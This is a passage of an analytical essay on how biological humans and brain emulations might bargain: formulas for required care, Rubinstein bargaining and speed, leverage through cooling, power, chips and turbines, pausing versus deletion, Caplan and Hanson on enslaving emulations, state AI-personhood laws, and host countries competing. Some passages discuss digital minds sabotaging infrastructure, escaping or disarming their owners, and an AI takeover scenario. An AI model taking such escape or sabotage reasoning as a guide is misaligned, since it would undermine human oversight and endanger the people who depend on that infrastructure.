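where e is about 2.718 and κ is what the AI could achieve with all the resources. The scale sets the well-being of a fully satisfied humanity at 1. With s at 5, the required care is 0.35 when κ is 1, about 0.84 when κ is 10, and 0.98 when κ is 100. The more the AI can do with a fifth of the world's resources, the more it has to care in order to leave them to humans.

The choice of units changes the exact numbers but not the rise in required care toward 1. That rise requires the AI's goals to be insatiable, so that extra resources keep becoming more valuable to it relative to their value for humans. In Mohseni's search, combinations with high independence, high bargaining power and heavy human losses from conflict needed a median care of 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals grew with its abilities, and 0.51 if it did not. The required care also stops rising if human productivity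 keeps pace, and it stays at 0.73 if s always equals κ.

Emulations may provide for some humans out of affection, since few people want unlimited resources and most would give up a good deal to keep their families comfortable. But that affection is for particular people, so an emulated mother would look after her daughter and might give nothing to the retired teacher down the street.

General benevolence could help even less. If emulations became as cheap as Hanson imagined in 1994, the electricity for one household could support dozens of them. An emulation that cared equally about everyone might conclude that the electricity would do more good powering emulations. In the formula, a weight of 0.5 protects humans only while κ is below about 1.8.

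The first emulations could come from volunteers with quite ordinary values, but those values might not last either. Hanson expected investors to choose the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. After many rounds of copying, most emulations would descend from people who sought the highest long-term financial return for their line of copies, which is a nearly insatiable goal.

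Mohseni's result on competition between AI variants suggests roughly how quickly selfish emulations could catch up with generous ones. Suppose that generous emulations hold 99% of emulation wealth and give humans a fifth of what they could otherwise reinvest, while selfish emulations hold the other 1% and give nothing. If each group's wealth grows in proportion to what it keeps, the generous group's wealth doubles four times for every five doublings of the selfish group's. The two groups are equally rich after about 33 doublings of the selfish group's wealth. In an economy that doubles every twenty years, this takes more than six centuries. In Hanson's scenario, where the economy doubles every few weeks, it takes around two years.

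A penalty can stop this if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fraction of wealth confiscated, is at least a fifth. An inescapable 20% tax on the selfish group would also be enough. Generous emulations might welcome a tax on everyone, because without one each of them would prefer that the others paid. They would have to adopt it while they were still in the majority.

Friendship could also make emulations reluctant to join a conflict. Hanson compared a revolt by emulations to short people deciding one night to kill all the tall people. Short people don't do this, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson recommended letting emulations live, work and trade with everyone else. He also warned against treating them as property or singling them out for heavy taxes. The 20% tax is hard to reconcile with this advice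 unless humans pay it too.

Differences in speed would separate emulations from humans even if the law did not. Suppose an emulation has dinner with a biological friend every week. If it runs at five times human speed, it waits five weeks between dinners, and the friendship can survive that. At a thousand times human speed, it waits nineteen years. Human loyalties would therefore help most at the beginning, while emulations were few, slow and still close to the people they had known before the scan.

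### Would fast minds be impatient?

Mohseni uses "bargaining power" as a broad term for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed of action. In the standard model of haggling, however, speed could be a serious handicap for emulations.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two players who divide a pie by taking turns making offers. Whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. Suppose each round of delay makes the pie worth 10% less to both players. A player who proposes to keep a share x must leave the other enough that they gain nothing by refusing. The other could refuse and keep x in the next round, which is worth 0.9x today. So 1 − x = 0.9x, and x is about 53%. The players agree immediately because both can work out how further bargaining would go.

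When the rounds are very short, going first hardly matters, and the split depends only on how impatient each side is. Binmore and colleagues give the result in terms of discount rates, which measure how quickly a payoff loses value to someone who has to wait for it:

a side's share of the gain = the other side's discount rate / the sum of both rates.

Suppose that a biological human discounts the future by 5% per calendar year and an emulation by 5% per subjective year. An emulation running at five times human speed then discounts the future by about 25% per calendar year. Humans take 25/30 of the gain, so in the first example they get 60 instead of 40. If emulations run at a thousand times human speed, humans take 99.9% of the gain.

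Real people rarely accept anything so lopsided. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal costs of delay and found that fairness, learning and rational calculation all shaped the outcome. Players were inclined to refuse inequitable offers. Emulations would presumably do the same, since they would have human minds. It is harder to say whether biological humans would be as fair to an emulation as to each other. The closest evidence concerns AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players faced one opponent labeled human and one labeled AI. Those who made a deal with just one of them kept 5.26 points on average with the "human" and 5.37 with the "AI", a difference too small to rule out chance even after statistical adjustment.

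A more basic problem is that the formula assumes both sides take equally long to reply. The more value a side loses while preparing its own counteroffer, the weaker its position. An emulation running a thousand times faster loses value a thousand times faster, but it also needs only a thousandth of the time to reply, so the two effects cancel and the split is equal again. If the human side needs ten times as long as one person would, because a legislature has to vote on every offer, humans get only one-eleventh of the gain.

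Borrowing would make personal impatience matter even less. If anyone can lend or borrow at 10% a year, an emulation that expects 110 next year can borrow 100 and spend it today, so a year's delay costs it about 10% however long the year feels. The delay costs a human the same, so the two have equal discount rates and split the gain equally. Hanson noted in 1994 that a given interest rate would seem smaller to a fast upload, which would make saving less attractive. But if fast uploads could also make wealth grow faster, market interest rates would rise with their speed, and slower people would be much more tempted to save. A higher rate would make delay more expensive for both sides equally, so it would favor neither.

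This works only if someone will lend to emulations before the dispute ends. A law that barred them from borrowing would make them impatient again, unless they could borrow from one another.

An emulation could also pause between offers, so that it would hardly notice a year's delay. Pausing would save money too, because storing an emulation is much cheaper than running it. In a version of Rubinstein's model where each round costs each side a fixed amount, the side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of what is being divided, even if the difference in cost is small. Biological humans would need food throughout the negotiations, but emulations could keep only a few negotiators running and archive everyone else, provided they trusted somebody to wake them.

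Even the negotiators who stayed awake might be more patient than the simple calculation implies. In a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, people discount the future less the longer they think about a choice, and fast emulations would have plenty of time to think.

Fear of a breakdown can matter more than impatience. Binmore and colleagues consider talks that an outside event might end at any moment. If the chance of this is high compared with both sides' discount rates, the two sides have nearly equal bargaining power. If such an event happened about once a year on average, the emulation running at five times human speed would concede 54% of the gain to humans instead of 83%.

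All these versions assume that the fallbacks stay the same while the two sides bargain, but in the early emulation era they would change. Suppose that emulations can produce 30 alone this year and 85 alone from next year on. If the two sides make a new deal every year, humans get 40 this year and 12.5 each year after. At 10% interest, this is worth the same as 15 a year forever. Even though emulations badly need humans today, they would have no reason to offer a permanent deal worth more than that.

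If humans insisted on 40 a year permanently, emulations could refuse to cooperate for a year. They would lose 30 that year and gain 27.5 in every later year, putting them ahead early in the third year. They would prefer to sign only if they discounted the future by more than about 92% a year. With ordinary human impatience, an emulation's discount rate would be well below that at five times human speed, but far above it at a thousand times human speed if the emulation could neither borrow nor pause.

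Patience is not always an advantage in bargaining when current choices affect later negotiations. Flamini's *Divide and Invest* (2020) models parties who decide how much of their joint income to invest and how to share the rest. In an earlier version, Flamini found that a more patient proposer may consume less than the other side, because someone who cares more about the future has more reason to invest.

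Waiting helps emulations only if they can keep becoming more independent during the dispute. If the robots that would raise their output from 30 to 85 need human-made motors and human installers, a strike by those workers would keep the emulations' fallback at 30. The emulations would then lose 30 in each year of deadlock and get no closer to managing without humans. Humans might therefore gain more by withholding the parts and labor needed to replace human workers than by cutting off the emulations' electricity.

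## What could the owners of chips and power plants withhold?

A strike by motor makers could take months to hurt emulations, whereas shutting off a data center's cooling could stop them in under a minute. The quicker threat is more frightening but may give humans less leverage, because emulations can prepare for it with batteries and backup copies, and the people who carry it out start losing money immediately.

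### Electricity and cooling

Liquid-cooled servers overheat quickly when the liquid stops flowing. ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, cites measurements in which fully loaded servers began to slow themselves down after about 30 seconds. Those servers were designed for at most 160 watts, and today's run much hotter. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2018) tested different workloads, coolant temperatures and types of server, and found that a cooling failure could shut a data center down in less than a minute.

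An emulation would be especially sensitive to overheating. Its chips would have to exchange signals after every step of the simulation, so if one rack overheated and slowed down, all the others would have to wait. The data center's operators control the cooling pumps, so they could threaten to shut off cooling without help from a utility or a government.

Losing the grid connection is less serious, at least for the first few hours. Batteries take over at once. Operators have cut the usual battery time from 30 minutes in 2010 to about five, according to Agee in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, but five minutes is probably long enough for an emulation to save itself. If each chip could write one gigabyte a second to a nearby drive, it would save its 80 gigabytes in 80 seconds. By then, diesel generators should be starting. Mission Critical reports that the Uptime Institute,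 which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site.

On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure in Virginia took a high-voltage line out of service, and data centers across the region switched to backup power in response. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, suddenly lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, enough to power roughly 146 emulations at 26 megawatts each. After a smaller event in 2024, many sites had to be reconnected by hand, and the load did not return for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics.

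A data center usually has only one utility to connect to, so a single company or regulator can cut it off. Some American developers, tired of waiting for a connection, now plan to build their own gas plants. The International Energy Agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants to power data centers by 2030, enough for roughly 600 to 1,000 emulations. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency calculates that a reliable supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. Emulations powered by a private plant would no longer need the utility, but they would depend on whoever supplies the gas.

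### Fuel, spare parts and repair crews

Once the stored diesel ran out, emulations would depend on truck drivers to deliver more. A large generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so one emulation would need about 6,500 liters an hour, or about one tanker truck every five hours.

Emulations could make their fuel last longer by taking turns running. Latitude Media describes an Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, with 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. Those generators could power about nine emulations. If the site had 12 hours of fuel for all nine and eight of them paused, the ninth could keep running for four and a half days. At five times human speed, it would experience that as about three weeks in which to negotiate.

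Some companies may soon keep bigger reserves. *Data Centers' Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* reports that business leaders in Texas, where the grid operator may cut off data centers when demand peaks, are considering 50 to 100 hours of backup generation. The Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported that conflict in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere. But many firms sell diesel and many people can drive a truck, so blocking fuel deliveries would probably require police at the gates.

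Machines also break. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of an AI takeover, points out that AI systems without humans would have to keep repairing and replacing their hardware just to avoid powering down. The same applies to emulations, because chips wear out whatever they are running.

If 1% of chips failed each month and suppliers refused to sell spares, twenty emulations with 20,000 chips each could pause one emulation and use its chips to repair the rest. The other nineteen would need 3,800 replacements a month, so they could keep running for about five months. They would have much less time if the repair crews walked out instead, unless robots could do the work, because nobody would be there to swap the chips and one broken coolant pump might be enough to stop everything.

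### New chips, transformers and turbines

New chips and power equipment take the longest to replace, and a few companies make most of them. A chokepoint is an input that emulations need and can get from only one supplier, or from a group of suppliers acting together. Chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC come close to being a chokepoint. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 73% in the first quarter of 2026, with Samsung next at 7%. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC also does the advanced packaging that AI chips require.

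TSMC's lead is not secure, however. Intel and Samsung both released devices made with 2-nanometer processes, the newest generation, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). If only TSMC refused to supply emulations, they would still get chips, though probably fewer or worse ones.

Different countries control new and existing chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that around three-quarters of Google's share is chips it designed itself. But the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to a presidential proclamation in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors,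 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Washington could order American companies to switch off existing emulations, but it would need Taiwan's help to stop new chips from reaching emulations in other countries.

Emulations need memory even more than processing power, and fast memory is already scarce. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) includes memory in a timeline of bottlenecks that runs to six years, along with chip packaging, transformers, gas turbines, grid connections and new transmission lines.

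In mid-2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) was reporting waits of up to four years for the largest units. American demand for power transformers has more than doubled since 2019, and Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that supply falls 30% short.

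Delivery times for gas turbines are even longer and have reached five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* reports that three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, control about 66% of the world's manufacturing capacity. If those three agreed not to supply emulations, the other 23 manufacturers in BloombergNEF's database could not quickly make up the difference.

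Refusing to sell new equipment limits how many more emulations there can be and how soon they can replace human workers. It does not harm emulations that are already running, at least until their hardware wears out.

The threat is also easy to believe while equipment is scarce. GE Vernova has orders for 116 gigawatts of turbines and is scheduling deliveries for 2031, as Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. The company could turn an emulation away and sell the same turbine to the next customer in line. But BloombergNEF expects manufacturing capacity to rise by more than half by 2030 and warns that the shortage could turn into a glut, and a company with an idle factory would find it much harder to turn away a customer.

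Emulations might also increase their numbers without new hardware. Cotra suggests that a self-sufficient population of AIs could at first multiply by distilling themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Emulations could try this too, if the smaller copies were still the same people.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

At $40,000 an hour per emulation, a company that switched off 20 of them would lose $800,000 an hour in rent. But AI developers are also competing for chips, so the company could probably find other customers. If finding them took a week, it would lose about $134 million. If nobody else wanted the chips, it would lose $7 billion a year.

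An owner's threat to withhold hardware would be most credible early in the emulation era, when emulations would be a small part of its business. The threat would become less credible if emulations came to rent most of the company's hardware. The IEA notes that technology companies already can't fund data centers entirely with their own money, so they increasingly depend on outside investors. An owner with loans to repay might not survive a long dispute.

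Owners also have little reason to act alone. A company that cuts off its emulations bears the whole loss, while any concession it wins may benefit all humans, and its rivals would readily take its customers. Even if the five largest owners acted together, the remaining 29% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could run about 290 emulations. Escaping the cutoff would be harder than that figure suggests, since much of the remaining capacity is scattered across small sites and in use by AI developers. Still, a company that wanted emulations could build a suitable cluster, so governments would need to enforce a lasting cutoff.

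People who own none of the hardware could attack it instead. Data centers have already been targets in war zones, according to the IEA. Unlike an owner who shuts hardware down, an attacker loses no rent. But an attacker might have trouble trading an end to the attacks for a concession, since other attackers could carry on.

Cutting power to emulations could hurt the human economy more than the owners of the chips and power plants. Losing 20 emulated specialists would hardly matter to most people. But if millions of emulations ran hospitals, banks and delivery networks, cutting their power would also cut humans off from their doctors and wages. Humans who threatened a shutdown would be threatening to destroy services they could not replace.

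Emulations could make the same threat. Computer chips are essential to all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, according to the proclamation on chip imports, and nuclear reactors use them to move control rods. Emulations that maintained such systems could sabotage them or refuse to work. In a long enough dispute, each side might be able to shut down something the other needed to survive.

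Emulations might be able to disturb the grid without switching themselves off, by moving their data centers to backup power all at once. This leaves the grid with too much electricity, so its voltage and frequency rise. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in 2024 pushed the American grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz for a few minutes. After the much larger loss in July 2026, PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and customers had no serious trouble.

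Twenty emulations would draw about a seventh as much power as the data centers in that event, so they could not do much damage this way. Two thousand would draw 52 gigawatts, more than half the load on PJM's grid that morning, although they would probably be spread over several grids. They would also have to return to the grid before their fuel ran out.

### Switching off a person

If emulations are persons, an owner who switched one off and deleted every copy would have killed someone. Many people would hesitate to do that even if they lost nothing by it, and some technicians would refuse to help. Emulations would know this, so they might not believe a threat to delete them.

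Owners' bargaining power therefore depends partly on their views about consciousness. Bryan Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and compares their pain to that of paper in a shredder. An owner who agreed would have no moral reason to spare them. If courts came to treat emulations as persons, deleting one could be murder, and humans would lose their most extreme threat. Emulations could gain bargaining power just by convincing people that they have feelings. They would also have good reason to fear owners who remained unconvinced, and might try to escape or disarm them before any dispute began.

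Pausing an emulation is a much milder threat when copies exist elsewhere. If the owner withholds the latest copy, the emulation's friends abroad may have to run an older one. The memory of 20,000 chips totals 1.6 petabytes, which would take about a day and a half to send at 100 gigabits a second. An emulation running at five times human speed could therefore lose about a week of memories. Sending only the changes might greatly reduce this loss.

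A pause can still do serious harm. A mother paused for five years would wake to find her daughter five years older, and she might find her own skills out of date and her savings spent on storage. But an owner can start with a short pause and end it once the two sides agree. A data center could run each emulation only on alternate days and rent the chips to an AI company on the others. The emulation would lose half its time while the owner lost almost no income, which makes this threat far more believable than a threat of deletion.

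### Choosing whom to copy

Humans might not need to threaten emulations if they could create only obedient ones, as Caplan argued in a July 2016 reply to Hanson. He thought the law would not protect emulations because most people would not see them as human. Their creators would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so he expected the creators to pick docile workers and treat them as slaves.

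Caplan also argued that copying would solve an old problem for slave owners, who do not know how much each worker can produce. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of the workforce. With emulations, the owner could make a few dozen copies of one worker, offer them life-or-death incentives, measure their best output, and then demand the same from every later copy. Caplan saw little reason for this control to weaken, since owners would breed emulations for docility as farmers breed livestock.

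Hanson had already reached a different conclusion in *The Future of Slavery*, a review of the economics of slavery. Slave owners have historically used close control and frequent pain for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. For complex work, where a resentful slave could do a lot of damage, they more often allowed some freedom and a share of the income. Hanson expected most emulation jobs to be complex, and thought that debt would motivate workers well enough without slavery. Docility might not be worth much either, because psychologists associate it most strongly with neuroticism, which tends to make workers less productive.

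In June 2016, before Hanson's review, Caplan cited the Soviet nuclear program as a case where terror worked. Stalin's top physicists risked execution and could not leave, and they built a bomb quickly. Caplan accepted that Soviet and Nazi slave laborers were usually unproductive, but he attributed this to the camps being mainly intended to crush enemies. One successful program is weak evidence that terror works for most skilled jobs, but it shows that people can do complex work under threat of death.

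The historical evidence for Hanson's view has problems too. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's claims were wrong and others open to dispute. Hanson also conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy, which makes past rates of slavery a poor guide.

A commenter on Hanson's post argued that if competition pushes wages down to 0.1% above an emulation's running costs, a slave owner can gain only that 0.1%, and guards or monitoring software could easily cost more. This argument applies only once wages have fallen that far. An owner who captured the first emulation of a brilliant engineer might gain much more.

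The biggest obstacle to Caplan's plan in the early emulation era would be its cost. Running 24 copies for a one-week trial, at $40,000 an hour each, would cost about $160 million. Developers would also have few people to choose from, since each scan would be a major project. The first scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that volunteers would have to expect decent treatment, unless developers were willing to kill people against their will. Hanson had successful professionals in mind, but a volunteer who was already dying might accept much worse terms.

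As emulations became cheaper, owners could test and select them more easily, but they would be harder to supervise if they also became faster. Peter McCluskey raised this problem in a comment on Caplan's post. If a human owner checked on each worker once a day, ordinary emulations running at Hanson's typical speed would go three or four years between inspections. Top managers, who might run faster still, would go unsupervised for millennia. McCluskey expected companies under close human control to lose out to companies that gave their managers more freedom or were founded by emulations.

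The objection hardly applies to the first emulations. At five times human speed, they would experience only five days between daily checks, and people working in shifts could check every hour. Owners could also use AI to watch faster emulations, if they trusted the AI. Caplan's prediction of lasting control therefore becomes less plausible as emulations speed up.

Hanson was not confident that humans would stay in control either. In an earlier exchange, he reminded Caplan's readers how little control stockholders have over public companies today. After the two debated in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied that he meant the figure as an upper limit.

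Control over creation also depends on keeping the files secure. Foreign backups would protect an emulation from deletion, but they would also let somebody else run it. One willing operator in one country would be enough, so a developer who wanted lasting control would have to keep every copy itself.

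## Could governments use land and law as leverage if emulations can move?

An operator who agreed to run an emulation abroad would need a building with 26 megawatts of power in some country. That country's government could refuse the grid connection, tax the machines, or fail to send police after a break-in. How much it could demand for its cooperation depends on how many other governments would host the operator.

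### What a host government has to offer

Permits are the easiest thing to withhold, because a government that refuses one before construction starts loses only the taxes and jobs it might have gained. Ohio lawmakers proposed new rules for data centers in June 2026, according to Trau's *Ohio lawmakers unveil data center regulations* (2026). But the same legislature has allowed data centers $2.1 billion in tax breaks, according to a local newsletter, Oplinger's *Monitoring the Ohio Lame-Duck Session* (2026), and an early draft of another bill would let utilities take private property for them. Governments already pay to attract data centers, which puts them in a weak position to charge the emulated people who might live there.

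Police protection may be worth more to emulations than land. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole one copy of an emulation could run millions of duplicates in secret and torture them to make them work. Torturing software need not leave physical evidence. An emulation would therefore value a police force that treated stealing a copy as kidnapping, and would want one in every country where a thief might run the stolen copy.

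The leverage governments get from protecting emulations against theft could grow while other kinds shrink. As long as an emulation needs 20,000 chips, anyone running a stolen copy needs them too, and investigators could find it by visiting a few dozen large sites. If emulations came to fit on a single chip, they would no longer need a government's permission for a power line, but they would have far more to fear from kidnappers because stolen copies would be easier to hide. Emulations might eventually hire their own guards, but the guards would still need a foreign government's consent to search a building in its country.

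A government's leverage over an emulation depends partly on whether courts treat it as property or as a person. If it is property, only its owner can sue when someone steals it, and the owner holds most of the leverage. If it is a person, it can own money, sign a lease and pay a fine, so the government has something to take away. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains a similar argument by the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems with property and contracts would be easier to hold to account. The argument works at least as well for emulations, who would already understand what it means to lose property.

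The law could also take a middle position, protecting an emulation from cruelty, as it protects a dog, but giving it no rights of its own. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of legal personhood. In the orthodox theory, a person is anything that has legal rights or duties, which is how corporations and ships qualify. In the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate elements, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. A government that adopted the bundle theory could grant the elements one at a time and keep some back for later negotiations.

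### Would current law count an emulation as a person?

No country has a law written for emulations, so courts would have to start from ordinary rules. People own or license software, so a company could own an emulation's file. A scan that destroyed the brain would probably count as a death, and the estate would go to the heirs, so an emulated mother could find that her daughter owned her house.

Several American states have gone further by ruling out personhood for AI in advance. Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, and AI Frontiers counts four that became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman shows that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Whether the other three laws would apply to an emulated human depends on their wording.

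Tennessee's law, which took its final form in April 2026, is the clearest. The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarizes it as excluding from the word "person" any artificial intelligence, computer algorithm, software program, computer hardware or machine. An emulation is a software program, whatever else it may be. The sponsors had other concerns, which appear in the title of the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). A sympathetic judge might use that history to read the law narrowly, but would have to explain why the exclusion of software programs does not cover emulations.

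The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making agency in the state from granting legal personhood to, or recognizing it in, eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and plants. The ban covers the rights of corporations as well as those of individuals. The last item on the list is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and the law defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*.

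An emulation has no cells and belongs to no taxonomic domain, so the last item does not cover it. The chapter does not define artificial intelligence. An emulation's lawyer could argue that nobody designed this intelligence and that the client was born human. The other side could cite a different chapter of Utah law, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 13-72-101* (2026), which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. An emulation running on chips fits that definition. If the court refused to borrow it, the court could still treat the servers as an inanimate object. Idaho's law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, raises the same problem because it names AI and inanimate objects without defining either.

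Pending bills would close some of these gaps. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* covers any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", a phrase that describes an emulation better than it describes most AI. The bill would declare such systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would exclude any AI system from the definition of a person and bar it from being anyone's spouse. Some of the newer bills would also stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

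Most state bills to deny AI legal personhood have stalled. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected Ohio to pass no AI regulations in 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but by June the state had adopted almost no AI rules (High Plains Public Radio, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

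*Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. An emulation would lack an embryo's human genes, though it would have memories of a human life. If legislators think personhood comes from descent or from being made in God's image, as Ohio's sponsor does, those memories may not persuade them to recognize an emulation as a person.

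The laws would move bargaining power from judges to legislators. Without them, an emulation could try to win rights in court and give nothing in return. In Utah, unless a judge found a gap in the wording, the emulation would have to persuade legislators to change the law, and they could ask for something in exchange. They can repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, but they would have to act on their own initiative. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, asked a Utah court to strike down the state's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

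Emulations might get some of what they want without legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, the laws already in force do not address whether a company can have managers who are not legal persons. A company could own chips, sign leases and sue while an emulation made all its decisions and a friendly human held the shares, though the emulation would have to trust that person. A ban on emulations holding corporate office would make this arrangement harder, but they could then look for a more accommodating state or country.

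### Files move faster than buildings

An emulation could send its file abroad in a few days, but some might refuse to travel that way. Hanson thought that without strong cryptography, emulations would be wary of being transmitted because of pirates. He imagined them preferring physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in. A cautious emulation might insist on travelling by courier.

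The chips could follow by air. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 20,000 chips would weigh around 325 tonnes and fill three large cargo planes. Customs officers could stop the planes. The building, its transformers and its cooling plant would have to stay, and equipping a new site could take years unless somebody already had an empty one ready.

This gives a government much more power after construction than before it. Economists who study mining and oil call this the obsolescing bargain, because a company can demand good terms only until it has invested its money. If moving would cost an owner six months' rent on one emulation's chips, or about $175 million, the owner would rather pay a surprise tax of $170 million than leave. But the tax falls on the owner and reaches the emulation only if the rent goes up. An emulation with a copy abroad could leave the owner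 to deal with the tax.

Owners would anticipate that a government might take advantage of them once they had built a data center. They could demand a binding contract before building, or choose a country with a long record of keeping its promises. Chips also become obsolete within several years, so owners would keep deciding where to put the next batch, and they would probably avoid a country whose government had taken advantage of them before.

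Hanson used mobility to argue against banning emulation altogether. He wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them. Even a world government might miss people who uploaded and copied themselves in secret. He also thought delay would do harm, because computers would keep improving during the ban. The first uploads after it would then be fast and cheap to copy from the start, and copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else could compete.

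The argument is strong for emulations that run on 16 watts, but weak if they need a power station. A country that broke an early ban would have to obtain 20,000 chips per emulation, and a few American companies own most of the world's supply. The United States, Taiwan and a few other countries could enforce a ban for some years without anything like a world government. Enforcement would get harder as hardware improved, and Hanson's warning about a sudden transition would apply more strongly each year.

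A single dissatisfied emulation could leave within a week, but a city of them would be less mobile. Its residents would want to stay within a few kilometers of each other, so they would have to leave together or lose their neighbors. A thousand emulations would need about as much computing capacity as the whole world had in March 2026. No other country could have that much idle hardware, so the city would have to stay and negotiate.

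A city of emulations might not be the weaker side in a dispute with its host government. Iceland generates about 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 2.3 gigawatts, and 88 emulations would use all of it. A small country that built power stations for such a city and depended on its taxes could not threaten to expel it without putting its own budget at risk.

A host government could lose all its leverage if its emulations could vote. Hanson noted that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once voters could copy themselves. Early on, cost would prevent abuse. But after twenty years of falling memory prices, an hour of emulation might cost $75. Somebody could then create 270,000 copies, about as many as Iceland has registered voters, and run each for an hour on election day for about $20 million. If Iceland let a copy vote only after it had run in the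 country for a year, the cost would rise to about $177 billion. A government could also grant emulations property and contract rights but keep the vote for biological humans, though emulations who remembered voting in the last election might resent that more than any tax.

### Three countries bid for one city

Competition between hosts may matter more than any host's laws. Mohseni proves a result about AI for cases where two or more identical human groups can supply something the AI needs. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI buys from the group that asks for least. Every group, including the chosen one, then gets only what it would have had with no deal. If the winner were getting any more, one of the losers could ask for slightly less and take its place. This holds however badly the AI needs the input.

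In an example with invented numbers, Norway, Canada and Chile are bidding to host one emulation city. The city and its host can produce 100 units a year together, while the emulations could produce 30 without a host. Each country had 25 units a year before emulations existed and now has 10 unless it gets a deal. If only Norway had a suitable site, a deal would produce a gain of 60, and splitting that equally would give Norway a total of 40 and the city 60.

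Suppose there are three possible sites. Norway asks for 40, Canada undercuts it by asking for 35, and Chile undercuts Canada by asking for 30. The bidding stops at 10, because a country that accepted less would be better off losing. The winner gets 10 and the city keeps 90. The city valued a site at up to 70 a year, yet all three governments end up far worse off than they were before emulations.

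This changes only a little if some countries need a deal more than others. If Norway's fallback were 6, Canada's 10 and Chile's 14, Norway would win by asking for just under 10, because Canada, with the second-lowest fallback, would undercut any price above 10.

Suppose instead that the three countries bargain together. They have 30 between them with no deal, and hosting still adds 60, so an equal split of that gain brings their total to 60, or 20 each. That is twice what they get by competing, but less than the 25 they started with, because three countries now share one site's earnings.

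Such an alliance would be hard to hold together. Norway could quietly offer to host the city for 25. The city would then keep 75 instead of 60, Norway would gain 5, and Canada and Chile would fall back to 10. Norway could ask for anything below 40 and the city would still prefer that to the joint deal. To be sure of keeping Norway, Canada and Chile would need to be able to take nearly 20 a year from it if it left.

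| | Host | Each other country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one possible host | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Three rival hosts | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Three hosts bargaining as one | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| One breaks ranks and asks for 25 | 25 | 10 | 75 |
| Three rivals, one with a site worth 15 more | 25 | 10 | 90 |

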